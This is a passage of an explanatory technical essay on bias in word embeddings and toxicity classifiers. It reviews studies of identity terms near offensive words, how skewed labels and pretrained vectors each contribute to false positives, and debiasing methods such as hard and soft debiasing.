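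In one study, researchers trained a linear classifier to tell positive words from negative ones and gave it typical first names from nine groups, including German, Turkish, Polish and Arabic names. German names scored positive and foreign ones negative, although names have no sentiment and should all have scored about zero. The difference between men and women in the word vectors also carried over undiminished into the classifier.

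Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues tried two ways of correcting this. The first was to edit the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, so that they no longer pointed towards "good" or "bad". The second was to correct the classifier's weights, which worked much better. This may be because editing a vector removes its component in only one direction, while the score θ · v adds up contributions from every direction, and the classifier had learned to use others as well. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues concluded that correcting the embedding, the remedy researchers usually propose, is not enough.

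### Names in film reviews

Neither of these experiments used labelled texts, so neither shows what happens when a classifier has both texts and vectors to learn from. Packer, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters*, ran a test at Google that comes closer to a real application:

1. Take 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews, and train a linear classifier on them with pretrained vectors. Repeat this with five different embeddings.
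2. Train another classifier on the same reviews without any pretrained vectors, as a control.
3. Take the 100 shortest reviews from a separate test set and add the words "reviewed by" and a first name to the end of each.
4. Compare the average scores for typically African-American and European-American names, and for male and female names.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with other samples of 2,000 reviews, to see how much the differences vary.

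The reviewer's name affected whether classifiers built on pretrained vectors rated a review as positive, although it should not have. The size of the effect depended on the embedding. A control confirmed that the classifiers had not learned these associations between names and sentiment from the reviews, so they must have come from the vectors.

This is a stronger design than Speer's because the control had the same labelled texts. The size of the effect is less informative, because Packer and colleagues chose the shortest reviews, where a name has the largest share of the average. The effect on a typical review would be smaller. The control was also unlikely to react to names, since few first names occur often in 2,000 reviews and a classifier without pretrained vectors has no other information about them.

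Someone who starts a small forum and labels a couple of thousand comments is in much the same position as the hypothetical developer in Google's example, unlike a large platform with millions of labelled comments.

### Association scores and detection accuracy

Elsafoury and colleagues looked for an effect on hate speech detection itself. They took the 15 embeddings for which they had measured how close marginalised groups are to swear words, and trained two neural networks with each. One was a simple network with two layers (MLP), and the other reads the words in order in both directions (BiLSTM). They kept the vectors frozen, so the training could not repair them. The four datasets consisted of labelled tweets:

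| Dataset | Tweets | Share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| HateEval (hate against women and immigrants) | 12,722 | 42% |
| Twitter-sexism | 14,742 | 23% |
| Twitter-racism | 13,349 | 15% |
| Twitter-hate (several kinds) | 5,569 | 25% |

Embeddings with a stronger offensive association were expected to detect hate better, since a network could use the association as a clue, but on the whole they did not. The Chan embedding had by far the highest association score for women, but it ranked only 8th of the 15 on sexist tweets with the BiLSTM and 11th with the MLP.

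Elsafoury and colleagues correlated the F1 scores with five measures of bias, including WEAT, RNSB and their own. Four datasets and two networks gave 40 correlations. Only one, between RNSB and the BiLSTM's F1 on HateEval (0.54), was statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, about two out of 40 would be significant by chance alone.

However, this is weak evidence that there is no link. With 15 embeddings, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate one. All eight correlations for the measure that Elsafoury and colleagues designed were positive, though small (0.10 to 0.40). One outlier, SSWE, may also have distorted the correlations considerably. It has only 50 numbers per word, and its F1 on sexist tweets with the MLP was 0.17, while no other embedding scored below 0.53.

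*Bias in word embeddings* provides some evidence that bias in word vectors can help classifiers detect sexist comments. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues collected equal numbers of sexist and non-sexist comments from the Facebook pages of German political parties and trained neural networks to tell them apart. The networks did better when the bias in the vectors resembled the bias in the comments. The best network, which used vectors trained on sexist comments, was 92% accurate. This fits the earlier finding that social media embeddings detect cyberbullying better than news and Wikipedia embeddings. But in both cases the better vectors came from text that used the same slang as the test data, which could explain the advantage even if bias played no part.

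### Why F1 cannot settle the question of fairness

Even a clear correlation with F1 would not show whether offensive neighbours lead a filter to remove harmless comments. F1 combines precision and recall, so a filter can have the same F1 for two groups while treating them very differently. Suppose a classifier gets 100 hateful and 300 harmless comments about each of two groups:

| | Hateful comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
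|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 of 100 | 20 of 300 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Group B | 80 of 100 | 60 of 300 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The classifier flags three times as many harmless comments about group B, but it also catches more of the hateful ones, and the two effects cancel out exactly. An inflated score for group B's name would explain this pattern, since it would raise the scores of hateful and harmless comments alike.

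Elsafoury and colleagues calculated one F1 score for each whole dataset, which hides even more. If most of the labelled comments that mention gay people are hateful, as in HateXplain, a classifier that flags every mention of "gay" may get a higher F1 than a fairer one. They left fairness to later work, and *Thesis Distillation* calls the effect of bias in embeddings on detection performance "inconclusive". It recommends that future research look for causes instead of correlations.

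Other measures of accuracy can have a similar blind spot. Kumar and Kumar (2021), in *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection*, trained classifiers on a collection of 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw had released, using either GloVe or fastText vectors. For each group, they calculated the probability that a toxic comment mentioning the group gets a higher score than a harmless comment mentioning it. In their largest LSTM (another network that reads words in order), the results were as follows:

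| Comments that mention | fastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 0.962 | 0.961 |
| women | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| Muslims | 0.911 | 0.909 |
| black people | 0.873 | 0.866 |
| gay or lesbian people | 0.863 | 0.862 |

The groups differ by up to ten percentage points and the embeddings by less than one, but the vectors could matter more than this small difference suggests. The measure compares comments about a group only with other comments about the same group. If the word "gay" raised the scores of all comments containing it by the same amount, their order would stay the same and so would the measure. Kumar and Kumar also tested no classifier without pretrained vectors, so a bias common to both embeddings would not show up as a difference between them.

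One study compared frozen vectors with vectors that were adjustable during training. Freezing the vectors worsened a combined score for accuracy and bias by about 0.5% on average. This is consistent with the idea that labelled comments can partly correct the vectors, although freezing also reduced accuracy alone by 0.4%.

### Changing the vectors on purpose

An intrinsic measure of bias, such as WEAT, uses only the word vectors, while a downstream measure uses the decisions of a finished system. Work on debiasing embeddings usually assumes that reducing intrinsic bias also reduces downstream bias, but Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no study that had confirmed this. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, they made the bias in their embeddings stronger or weaker and trained a new classifier each time.

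In one study, researchers trained word2vec and fastText vectors on tweets and altered the bias in them. They either removed selected sentences from the training text, such as those that pair "she" with "housekeeper", or moved chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart in the finished vectors. They fed the frozen vectors into a standard neural network for hate speech detection and tested it on 10,000 tweets that they had labelled by hand as aimed at men, at women or at neither. They measured the classifier's bias as the differences in precision and recall between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women.

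For English hate speech, WEAT showed no overall relationship with either gap. When the researchers analysed the two methods separately, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the recall gap when they moved the vectors directly, and a moderate negative one when they removed sentences. In Spanish, where they tested hate against women and against migrants, the few correlations were mostly negative or confined to one combination of method and embedding. They advise against relying on WEAT to judge whether a system is fair.

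The choice of vectors can affect which group suffers more errors, but WEAT did not reliably predict how. Before any alteration, the classifiers with fastText vectors had a precision 10 points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower. The labelled tweets and the type of network were the same, and both sets of vectors came from tweets, so changing the method of training the vectors was enough to reverse the precision gap. Recall was 6 points lower for hate aimed at men with both sets of vectors.

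WEAT might fail here because its word lists don't cover offensive words. The English lists that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used compare men and women with words for careers and family, mathematics and art, or science and art. An embedding could place "woman" near "poetry" without placing it near any insult, and closeness to "poetry" would probably have little effect on a hate speech classifier.

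### Matching the word lists to the task

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with better-matched lists. They took words typical of hateful and harmless tweets from the labelled data, along with words typical of tweets about men and about women. They also compared tweets in African-American English with tweets that a language model classified as white-sounding. Then they generated 45 embeddings with different degrees of bias.

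Matching the lists also made a large difference in another task, working out whether "he" or "she" in a sentence refers to the physician or the secretary. When the lists of occupations came from the test itself, WEAT scores had correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 with the gap in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. With the older lists, the correlations were close to zero or slightly negative. The wrong choice of words can therefore make the measures appear unrelated. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that the choice of dataset can have the same effect with language models. It repeated an earlier test in which the two kinds of measure had correlated strongly, but took the intrinsic measure on a different dataset, and the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025).

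In hate speech detection, matching the lists hardly helped. These are the correlations with WEAT:

| | Precision gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women, word2vec | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| Men and women, fastText | −0.14 | 0.21 |
| White and African-American English, word2vec | 0.24 | −0.20 |
| White and African-American English, fastText | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Only the 0.33 is statistically significant (p = 0.021). Katô and Miyao conclude that intrinsic measures can predict bias when a system links pronouns to occupations but not when it detects hate speech. They suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the classifier's decision depends on much more than the position of a few words.

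That conclusion seems right for anyone who wants to use WEAT as a safety check, but all eight correlations in the table have the expected sign, as do seven of the eight when RNSB replaces WEAT. If words typical of African-American English move closer to hateful words, the classifier should flag more tweets that use them. It would then have lower precision and higher recall for those tweets, so the precision gap (white minus African-American) should rise and the recall gap should fall. Katô and Miyao set up the gender lists the other way round, so the signs for gender should be reversed.

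This is only a hint, because precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions anyway, so the eight results are not independent. It would fit a real but small effect of the vectors, which a classifier trained on plenty of labelled tweets mostly overrides. The correlations between WEAT and the F1 gap, by contrast, have no consistent sign. Katô and Miyao expected this, for the same reason that the two invented groups above have the same F1.

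### Pretrained vectors against random ones

*Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) reports the moderation experiment that most resembles Google's test. The researchers trained the same three neural networks on the same labelled tweets, starting from either random vectors or pretrained ones (fastText trained on Wikipedia, or word2vec trained on Google News). They tested the trained networks on 1,152 artificial sentences, in 576 pairs that differed only in the gender of the person mentioned. The templates included "You are a (adjective) (identity term)" and "I hate (identity term)", and the adjectives and verbs were a mixture of friendly and offensive ones.

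One of their measures adds up how far the false positive rate for each gender is from the overall rate. With equal numbers of sentences for men and women, this sum equals the difference between the two false positive rates. The table gives it in percentage points, averaged over ten training runs. A GRU is another type of network that reads words in order, and adding attention lets it give more weight to some words than to others.

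| Labelled tweets | Network | Random vectors | fastText | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000, sexist or not | CNN | 24.9 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| | GRU | 13.6 | 28.4 | 25.4 |
| | GRU with attention | 21.9 | 36.5 | 30.6 |
| 60,000, abusive or not | CNN | 4.5 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| | GRU | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| | GRU with attention | 3.9 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

On the sexist tweets, pretrained vectors widened the gap in all six comparisons, by between 1 and 15 points, and the bias was always against sentences about women. On the larger dataset the gaps were small, and pretrained vectors narrowed them in four of six comparisons. The choice of labelled tweets mattered more than the choice of vectors. Even with random vectors, the networks trained on the sexist tweets had gaps of 14 to 25 points, and those gaps can't come from a pretrained embedding. The tweets in that dataset were collected by searching for terms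 such as "feminazi", so women were a common topic in the ones labelled sexist.

Offensive neighbours could explain the widening, but so could the closeness of ordinary related words. Pretrained vectors place "woman", "girl" and "female" close together, so a network that learns from the labelled tweets to associate "women" with abuse also comes to associate the related words with it. With random vectors, the network has to learn about each word separately. If this second explanation is right, the embedding spreads a bias from the labels without adding one of its own.

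The small gap of the GRU with random vectors is also weak evidence of fairness, because the network may have learned too little to respond much to any of the words. On the artificial sentences, it ranked an abusive sentence above a harmless one only 54% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

### What a decisive test would hold fixed

Replacing pretrained vectors with random ones changes too many things at once. It removes the offensive neighbours, but also nearly everything else that the classifier could have known about the words. A comparison of GloVe and fastText has a similar problem, because the two differ in how well they represent thousands of other words. A decisive test would change only how close the identity terms are to offensive words, and keep the following the same:

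- the rest of the embedding, including the similarities among ordinary words and among the identity terms themselves
- the labelled comments
- the type of classifier, its settings and the random numbers that it starts from
- the cut-off score for flagging a comment

The method that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used to move word pairs could produce one copy of an embedding with the identity terms close to slurs and another with them further away. In a third copy, some ordinary words of similar frequency should be moved by the same distance, in case moving a vector is harmful in itself. The classifier should be trained many times on each copy, since a difference of a few points between two single runs could be chance.

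The main outcome should be the false positive rate for harmless comments that mention each group, reported alongside the false negative rate. Artificial sentences, like those in Park and colleagues' test, are useful because only one word changes between them. Real comments by members of the groups are just as important, because people rarely write sentences like "Being (identity term) is nice".

A separate step should then vary the labelled comments. One set could contain many harmless comments about a group, another mostly hateful ones, and a third no comments about the group. If inherited scores are the problem, moving the identity terms away from slurs should reduce false positives most with the third set, where the classifier's only information about those terms comes from the vectors. If the gap appears mainly with the mostly hateful set and hardly changes when the vectors move, the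 labels are the cause.

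## When labelled comments create the association

If most of the training comments that contain "gay" are abusive, a classifier can learn from the labels alone to treat the word as a sign of abuse. If the classifier also adjusts its word vectors during training, the vector for "gay" moves towards those of swear words. The word will then have offensive neighbours in the finished classifier, but in this case they are a result of the skewed comments, not the original cause of the error.

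### How labels move word vectors

If the averaging classifier described earlier has trainable word vectors, the program corrects them along with the weights θ. After each comment of n words, it changes the vector v of every word in the comment:

new v = v + η × e × θ/n

Here η is a small constant that sets the step size, and e is the error, which is positive if the score was too low and negative if it was too high. Every change is a multiple of θ, so words that occur mainly in abusive comments all move in the same direction, whatever they mean.

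Suppose θ stays at (1, 0, 0), a swear word starts at (0, 1, 0) and an identity term starts at (0, 0, 1). The two words start with a cosine similarity of 0. If training moves the swear word to (3, 1, 0) and the identity term to (2, 0, 1), their similarity rises to 6/(√10 × √5), or about 0.85, even if the two words never occurred in the same comment.

Neighbours that arise from labels should also differ from those in a pretrained embedding. Shared contexts bring "gay" close to slurs for gay people in particular, while labels bring it close to any word that signals abuse, such as "moron".

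### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied the problem at Jigsaw in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. Early classifiers there had given high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The training data was 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

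"Gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay")

About 9.6% of the comments were toxic, so the answer is 0.03 × 0.096/0.005, or about 58%. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to other terms. The results are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

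| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Share of its comments that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
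| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The skew is severe for "gay", "queer" and "homosexual", but "black" and "feminist" are close to the average for all comments.

To measure the effect on a classifier, Dixon and colleagues put identity terms into templates such as "I am a (identity) person, ask me anything" and "I hate all (identity)". This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They then tried to correct the classifier by adding harmless text:

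1. Find the identity terms with the most disproportionate share of toxic comments.
2. Take passages containing those terms from Wikipedia articles, and assume that they are harmless. (A check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%.)
3. Add enough of them to bring each term's share of toxic comments down to the average. Do this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length.

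This took only 4,620 passages, which increased the training data by 3.6%. The researchers added 4,620 random passages to a control classifier's training data instead, and trained each version ten times. The false positive gap in the table below adds up how far each identity term's false positive rate is from the overall rate. The false negative gap does the same for false negatives. AUC is the probability that a toxic text gets a higher score than a harmless one.

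| | Original comments | With random passages | With balancing passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive gap | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False negative gap | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on real comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The paper's charts cover 50 terms, so the gap for a single classifier cannot exceed 50. The published figures are higher, so they are probably totals for all ten training runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points before the correction and 11 afterwards.

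The balancing passages reduced the false positive gap by 29% with almost no loss of accuracy, while the random ones did not reduce it. Since the network was the same each time, this is good evidence that the skewed comments caused part of the error. But most of the gap remained, and the frequencies do not explain all of it. "Bisexual" comes second, after "queer", in the chart of the original classifier's false positive rates, which seems to run from highest to lowest. Yet only about 3% of the comments containing "bisexual" were toxic, well below the average.

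A likely explanation is that "bisexual" got its score from "gay" and "lesbian". The word occurred in only about 40 comments, so the classifier had little to learn from. Jigsaw's teaching code, which notebook.community's *Hands-on Tutorial* reproduces, loads GloVe-Wikipedia vectors and keeps them frozen. If Dixon and colleagues did the same, a bias learned from the labels on comments containing one word could have spread to its neighbours.

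The harm also depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes every comment above a cut-off, inflated scores for comments containing "gay" make it hard to discuss gay people. But if moderators read all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments that mention "gay" may appear sooner than others. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish bias in a classifier from unfairness in its use.

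Templates are a crude substitute for real comments, and Jigsaw later moved away from them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a large test set of online comments in which paid raters had marked references to identity.

### Swear words near "gay" inside a classifier

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a network on 95,692 of these Wikipedia comments. The network started from random word vectors, so its associations could not have come from a pretrained embedding. It gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. After training, the ten nearest neighbours of "gay" were all insults or swear words, if we count "pathetic" and "suck", and only one was a slur for gay people. For "homosexual", nine of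 the ten were crude or insulting, and the tenth was "gay".

To correct the network, Liu and Avci penalised it for relying on identity terms. They first needed to measure how much each word contributes to a score, which they did with a method called integrated gradients. It starts from an uninformative input x′, moves towards the real comment x in small steps, and adds up how strongly the score f reacts to each number i in the word vectors along the way:

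aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the uninformative input to 1 at the real comment. A word's contribution, or attribution, is the sum of the values for all the numbers in its vector. For the raw score of the averaging classifier, starting from vectors of zeros, this is simply θ · v/n. Liu and Avci then trained the network to minimise

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of the squared attributions of the identity terms)

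where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose a value of one million.

The average attribution of "gay" fell from 0.272 to zero, and "I am gay" and "I am straight" both ended up at about 14%. The neighbours of "gay" now included "tweaking", "heartening" and "desire", and the closest was a filler symbol that the program adds to short comments. "Homosexual" had neighbours such as "scorecard" and "nitrites". These neighbours are not sensible either, because the network was learning to detect abuse, and a word that has no bearing on abuse can end up near almost any other word.

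Liu and Avci kept the penalty from acting on the vectors directly, partly because the calculation would have been slow, so the vectors changed only because the rest of the network had changed. This supports the view that the swear words near "gay" were a by-product of what the network had learned from the labels.

They compared the penalty with two other remedies. One replaced every identity term with the same special token, so that the network could not tell "gay" from "straight". The other multiplied the loss by ten for comments containing identity terms. The gap in the last column is the same kind of sum that Dixon and colleagues used.

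| Method | F1, all comments | F1, comments with identity terms | AUC on templates | False positive gap on templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Extra weight for identity comments | 0.739 | 0.704 | 0.850 | 2.90 |
| One token for all identity terms | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Penalty throughout training | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.952 | 0.01 |
| Penalty added after training | 0.720 | 0.660 | 0.925 | 0.00 |

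The extra weight made the bias slightly worse, and "gay" kept its offensive neighbours. This is expected if the labels are the problem, since the network then learns more from the skewed comments. The token removed the gap by design but made the filter miss more abuse. False negatives rose from 5.7% to 8.1% of all real comments with identity terms.

The token may remove useful information, as Liu and Avci suggest, but this can't be the whole reason. False negatives also rose by 1.2 percentage points in the full dataset. Unless at least half of all comments contain an identity term, the network must also have become worse at classifying comments without one. The comparison may therefore overstate how much the token harms performance.

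The penalty almost eliminated the false positive gap on templates, but false positives among real comments with identity terms fell only from 1.1% to 0.8%. Someone also has to supply the list of identity terms, and the network learns to ignore those terms even when a writer uses "gay" as an insult.

### Neighbours learned from hateful tweets

*Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets* (Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar change with about 16,000 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither. It compares neighbours in GloVe-Twitter with those in vectors that the study's networks had adjusted to the labels. The table gives the first seven words of each list, with hyphens masking letters in the obscenities.

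| Word | GloVe-Twitter | After training on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| "pakistan" | karachi, pakistani, lahore, india, taliban, punjab, islamabad | mohammed, murderer, pedophile, religion, terrorism, islamic, muslim |
| "female" | male, woman, females, women, girl, other, artist | sexist, feminists, feminism, b-tch, feminist, blonde, b-tches |
| "muslims" | christians, muslim, hindus, jews, terrorists, islam, sikhs | islam, prophet, quran, slave, jews, slavery, pedophile |

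Before training on the labels, GloVe-Twitter already had "terrorists" near "muslims" and returned mostly insults for "queer". The obscenities near "female" and the accusations near "pakistan" appeared only after that training.

The choice of tweets explains much of this. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) note in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that most of the tweets labelled racist in this collection are anti-Muslim, and most of those labelled sexist concern an Australian television show. A network trained on these tweets has few other examples of how people write about Pakistan.

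Badjatiya and colleagues initialised some networks with random vectors and others with GloVe vectors, and do not say which produced these lists. The omission matters little for "female", because its GloVe neighbours included no insults that the network could have kept.

### The dispute over Perspective

In August 2017, a month after the tutorial on Italian and Mexican food, Robyn Speer tried similar sentences on Perspective and published the scores in ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*. Each score is Perspective's estimate of how likely people are to find a text toxic.

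| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| "Hello, my name is Emily" | 4% |
| "Hello, my name is Shaniqua" | 21% |
| "Let's go get Italian food" | 9% |
| "Let's go get Mexican food" | 29% |
| "Christianity is a major world religion" | 37% |
| "Islam is a major world religion" | 66% |

Speer concluded that Perspective worked exactly like the tutorial's classifier and that it treated "whatever word2vec thinks is bad" as toxic. Speer inferred this from the resemblance between the two sets of results, and the post gave no evidence about how Google had built the system.

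A month later, Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% and "I am a black trans woman with HIV" scored 77%, while "I am a man" scored very low. Jigsaw replied that Perspective was still a work in progress and that it expected false positives. Roberts (2017), in *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, reported an explanation from an unnamed person familiar with Jigsaw, who said that the training comments containing such phrases were likely to contain swear words or other offensive language.

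Dixon and colleagues gave the same explanation, as did *Pinpointing the Bias*, a Google page for software developers. According to Google, a second audit of Perspective's training data found that most comments containing identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic. The model had learned the connection from accurate labels, since most of these comments really were toxic.

In April 2018, Speer added an epilogue to the ConceptNet post, conceding that Perspective was not built on word2vec but arguing that it had learned the same biases. The Perspective team had also told Speer that names such as "DeShawn" scored higher because they were missing from the system's vocabulary, whereas typical white American names were all in it. This could explain the scores for names, although a filter that gives unknown words higher scores still puts people with less common names at a disadvantage.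 It cannot explain the score for "Mexican", which is too common a word to be missing.

Speer was therefore wrong about word2vec, and the training comments are a convincing explanation for "gay" but a weaker one for some of the other words. In the Wikipedia data, only about 11% of the comments containing "black" and 19% of those containing "muslim" were toxic, not the majority that Google described. Perspective's developers also had access to the *New York Times* comment archive, where the proportions may have been different.

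The concession about word2vec does not rule out other pretrained vectors either. Jigsaw's teaching code used GloVe, though this does not establish that Perspective did. Associations in either the pretrained vectors or the labelled comments would likely produce high scores for identity terms, so Speer's test sentences could reveal the error but not its source.

### Telling the two sources apart

The easiest check is to count the labels before training. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) measures the skew as the difference between the share of comments about one group that are toxic and the share for another group. If the difference is close to zero, the labels are unlikely to be the source of a gap between those groups, though the classifier could still pick up a bias from related words.

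A second check is to train a classifier without pretrained vectors. If the error persists, the labels are enough to produce it. Davidson and colleagues used only counts of words and short phrases, to keep any bias from pretrained vectors out of their results. They trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and applied them to tweets from users whose language resembled that of either black or white Americans. One classifier flagged 17% of the first group's tweets as offensive and 6.5% of the second group's. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so some of the difference could reflect how often each group swears. The difference usually shrank when the researchers compared only tweets containing the same offensive word, but it did not disappear.

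*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019) tested classifiers on labelled comments. In its collection, 14.9% of the comments that mentioned an identity were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. A simple classifier based on word counts wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless comments that mentioned an identity and 1% of those that did not. An LSTM with GloVe vectors wrongly flagged 4% and 2% respectively. The gap was about two percentage points with or without pretrained vectors, although the two classifiers also differed in other ways.

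The film-review experiment at Google also included a classifier without pretrained vectors, but for the opposite purpose, to show that a bias had come from the vectors.

Comparing frozen with trainable vectors helps to show where the offensive neighbours came from. Frozen vectors do not change during training, so any slur near "gay" was there before training began. With trainable vectors, one can list the neighbours before and after training, as Badjatiya and colleagues did. Even with frozen vectors, a classifier trained on skewed labels can still learn weights that give "gay" a high score.

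A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, illustrates this with the Wikipedia comments and frozen GloVe vectors. Comments with words for sexual orientation made up only 1.3% of the data, and 37% of them were toxic. The ordinary classifier had a false positive rate of less than 2% overall but a much higher one for these comments. The tutorial then trained the same network with the added constraint that the false positive rate for these comments be at most 2%. This lowered the rate considerably and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The vectors may have contributed to the original error, but training could reduce it without changing them.

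Park and colleagues changed the labelled comments and the vectors separately, using their 18,000 tweets labelled sexist or not. In one case, they replaced the word2vec vectors with a published version edited to remove gender stereotypes. In the other, they added copies of the tweets with male and female words swapped, so that neither gender was a clue to the label. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the false positive rates for sentences about men and sentences about women.

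| Network | No correction | Debiased vectors | Swapped tweets added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 26.3 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| GRU | 25.4 | 27.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| GRU with attention | 30.6 | 33.0 | 9.8 | 5.9 |

Changing the tweets reduced the gap by 60% to 84% and lowered the AUC on the original test tweets by only about 0.01. Changing only the vectors slightly widened the gap. *Thesis Distillation* similarly reports that skewed training data affected the fairness of context-reading models more than bias from pretraining did, and that altering the data was the most effective remedy.

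Park and colleagues' edited vectors were meant to remove gender stereotypes in general and may have left "woman" as close to insults as before, so the study did not test offensive neighbours specifically. However, once the swapped tweets were in the training data, the edited vectors narrowed the gap further in all three networks, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. The original vectors may therefore add a small bias that is hard to see while the labels are so skewed.

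## Debiasing the vectors and deleting offensive words

A developer who finds slurs near "gay" can alter the vectors to weaken the association, or remove the offensive words. Most research on altering vectors concerns gender stereotypes, such as the closeness of "nurse" to "woman", so its results apply to slurs only indirectly. Removing words is much simpler, but it mainly changes the neighbour list and leaves the vector for "gay" unchanged.

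### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, introduced the best-known method, hard debiasing. They worked with the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, scaled to length 1. Among the analogies they give for "he" and "she" is one that pairs "coward" with a sexual insult for women. Hard debiasing has three steps:

1. **Find the direction.** Take ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtract one vector from the other in each pair. Then find the direction that accounts for most of the variation in these differences (their first principal component). Call it g, with length 1.
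2. **Neutralise.** From the vector w of each word that ought to have no gender, subtract its projection on g, and scale the result back to length 1: w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|
3. **Equalise.** For each pair such as "woman" and "man", replace the parts of the two vectors that do not lie along g with their average. Then make the parts along g equal in size and opposite in sign, so that both vectors have length 1.

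Suppose g is (1, 0, 0) and the vectors are as follows:

- "woman": (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- "man": (−0.28, 0.96, 0)
- a swear word: (0.48, 0.6, 0.64)

Neutralising the swear word removes the 0.48 and leaves (0, 0.6, 0.64), which is about (0, 0.68, 0.73) when scaled to length 1. This overshoots, because the swear word is now closer to "man", which has the larger second number. Equalising gives both words in the pair the average of their second numbers, 0.88, making them (0.475, 0.88, 0) and (−0.475, 0.88, 0).

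| | Similarity of the swear word to "woman" | Similarity to "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| After neutralising | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| After equalising | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Bolukbasi and colleagues proved that a neutralised word always ends up equally similar to both members of an equalised pair, but the similarity can still be high. In the example, debiasing moves "man" closer to the swear word. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only "woman" before debiasing and both words afterwards.

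The method should also remove gender from stereotyped words such as "nurse" but keep it in words gendered by definition, such as "queen". It needs a list of words to leave alone because the gender direction doesn't separate the two kinds. When crowd workers suggested words of both kinds, comparing each word with "she" and "he" gave the expected gender for 92% of the words gendered by definition and 89% of the stereotyped ones. A slur for women also refers to women by definition, so a strict reading of the rule would leave it near "woman".

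Equalising can destroy useful distinctions too. People speak of "grandfathering" a regulation but not of "grandmothering" one, and a system with equalised vectors loses this difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a milder version, soft debiasing, which looks for one matrix A to apply to all the vectors. It makes the following quantity small:

|(AW)ᵀ(AW) − WᵀW|² + λ|(AN)ᵀ(AB)|²

W contains all the word vectors, N the vectors of the neutral words and B the bias directions. The first term penalises changes in the similarities between words, and the second penalises any remaining bias in the neutral words. A larger λ removes more bias but allows larger changes in the similarities.

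### Several groups at once

A single line between two words is of little use for religion or race. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended the first step to sets of any size, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque" for religion. The program subtracts each set's average from the vectors in that set, pools the results from all the sets, and finds the few directions that account for most of the variation. Neutralising then removes a word's projection on each of these directions.

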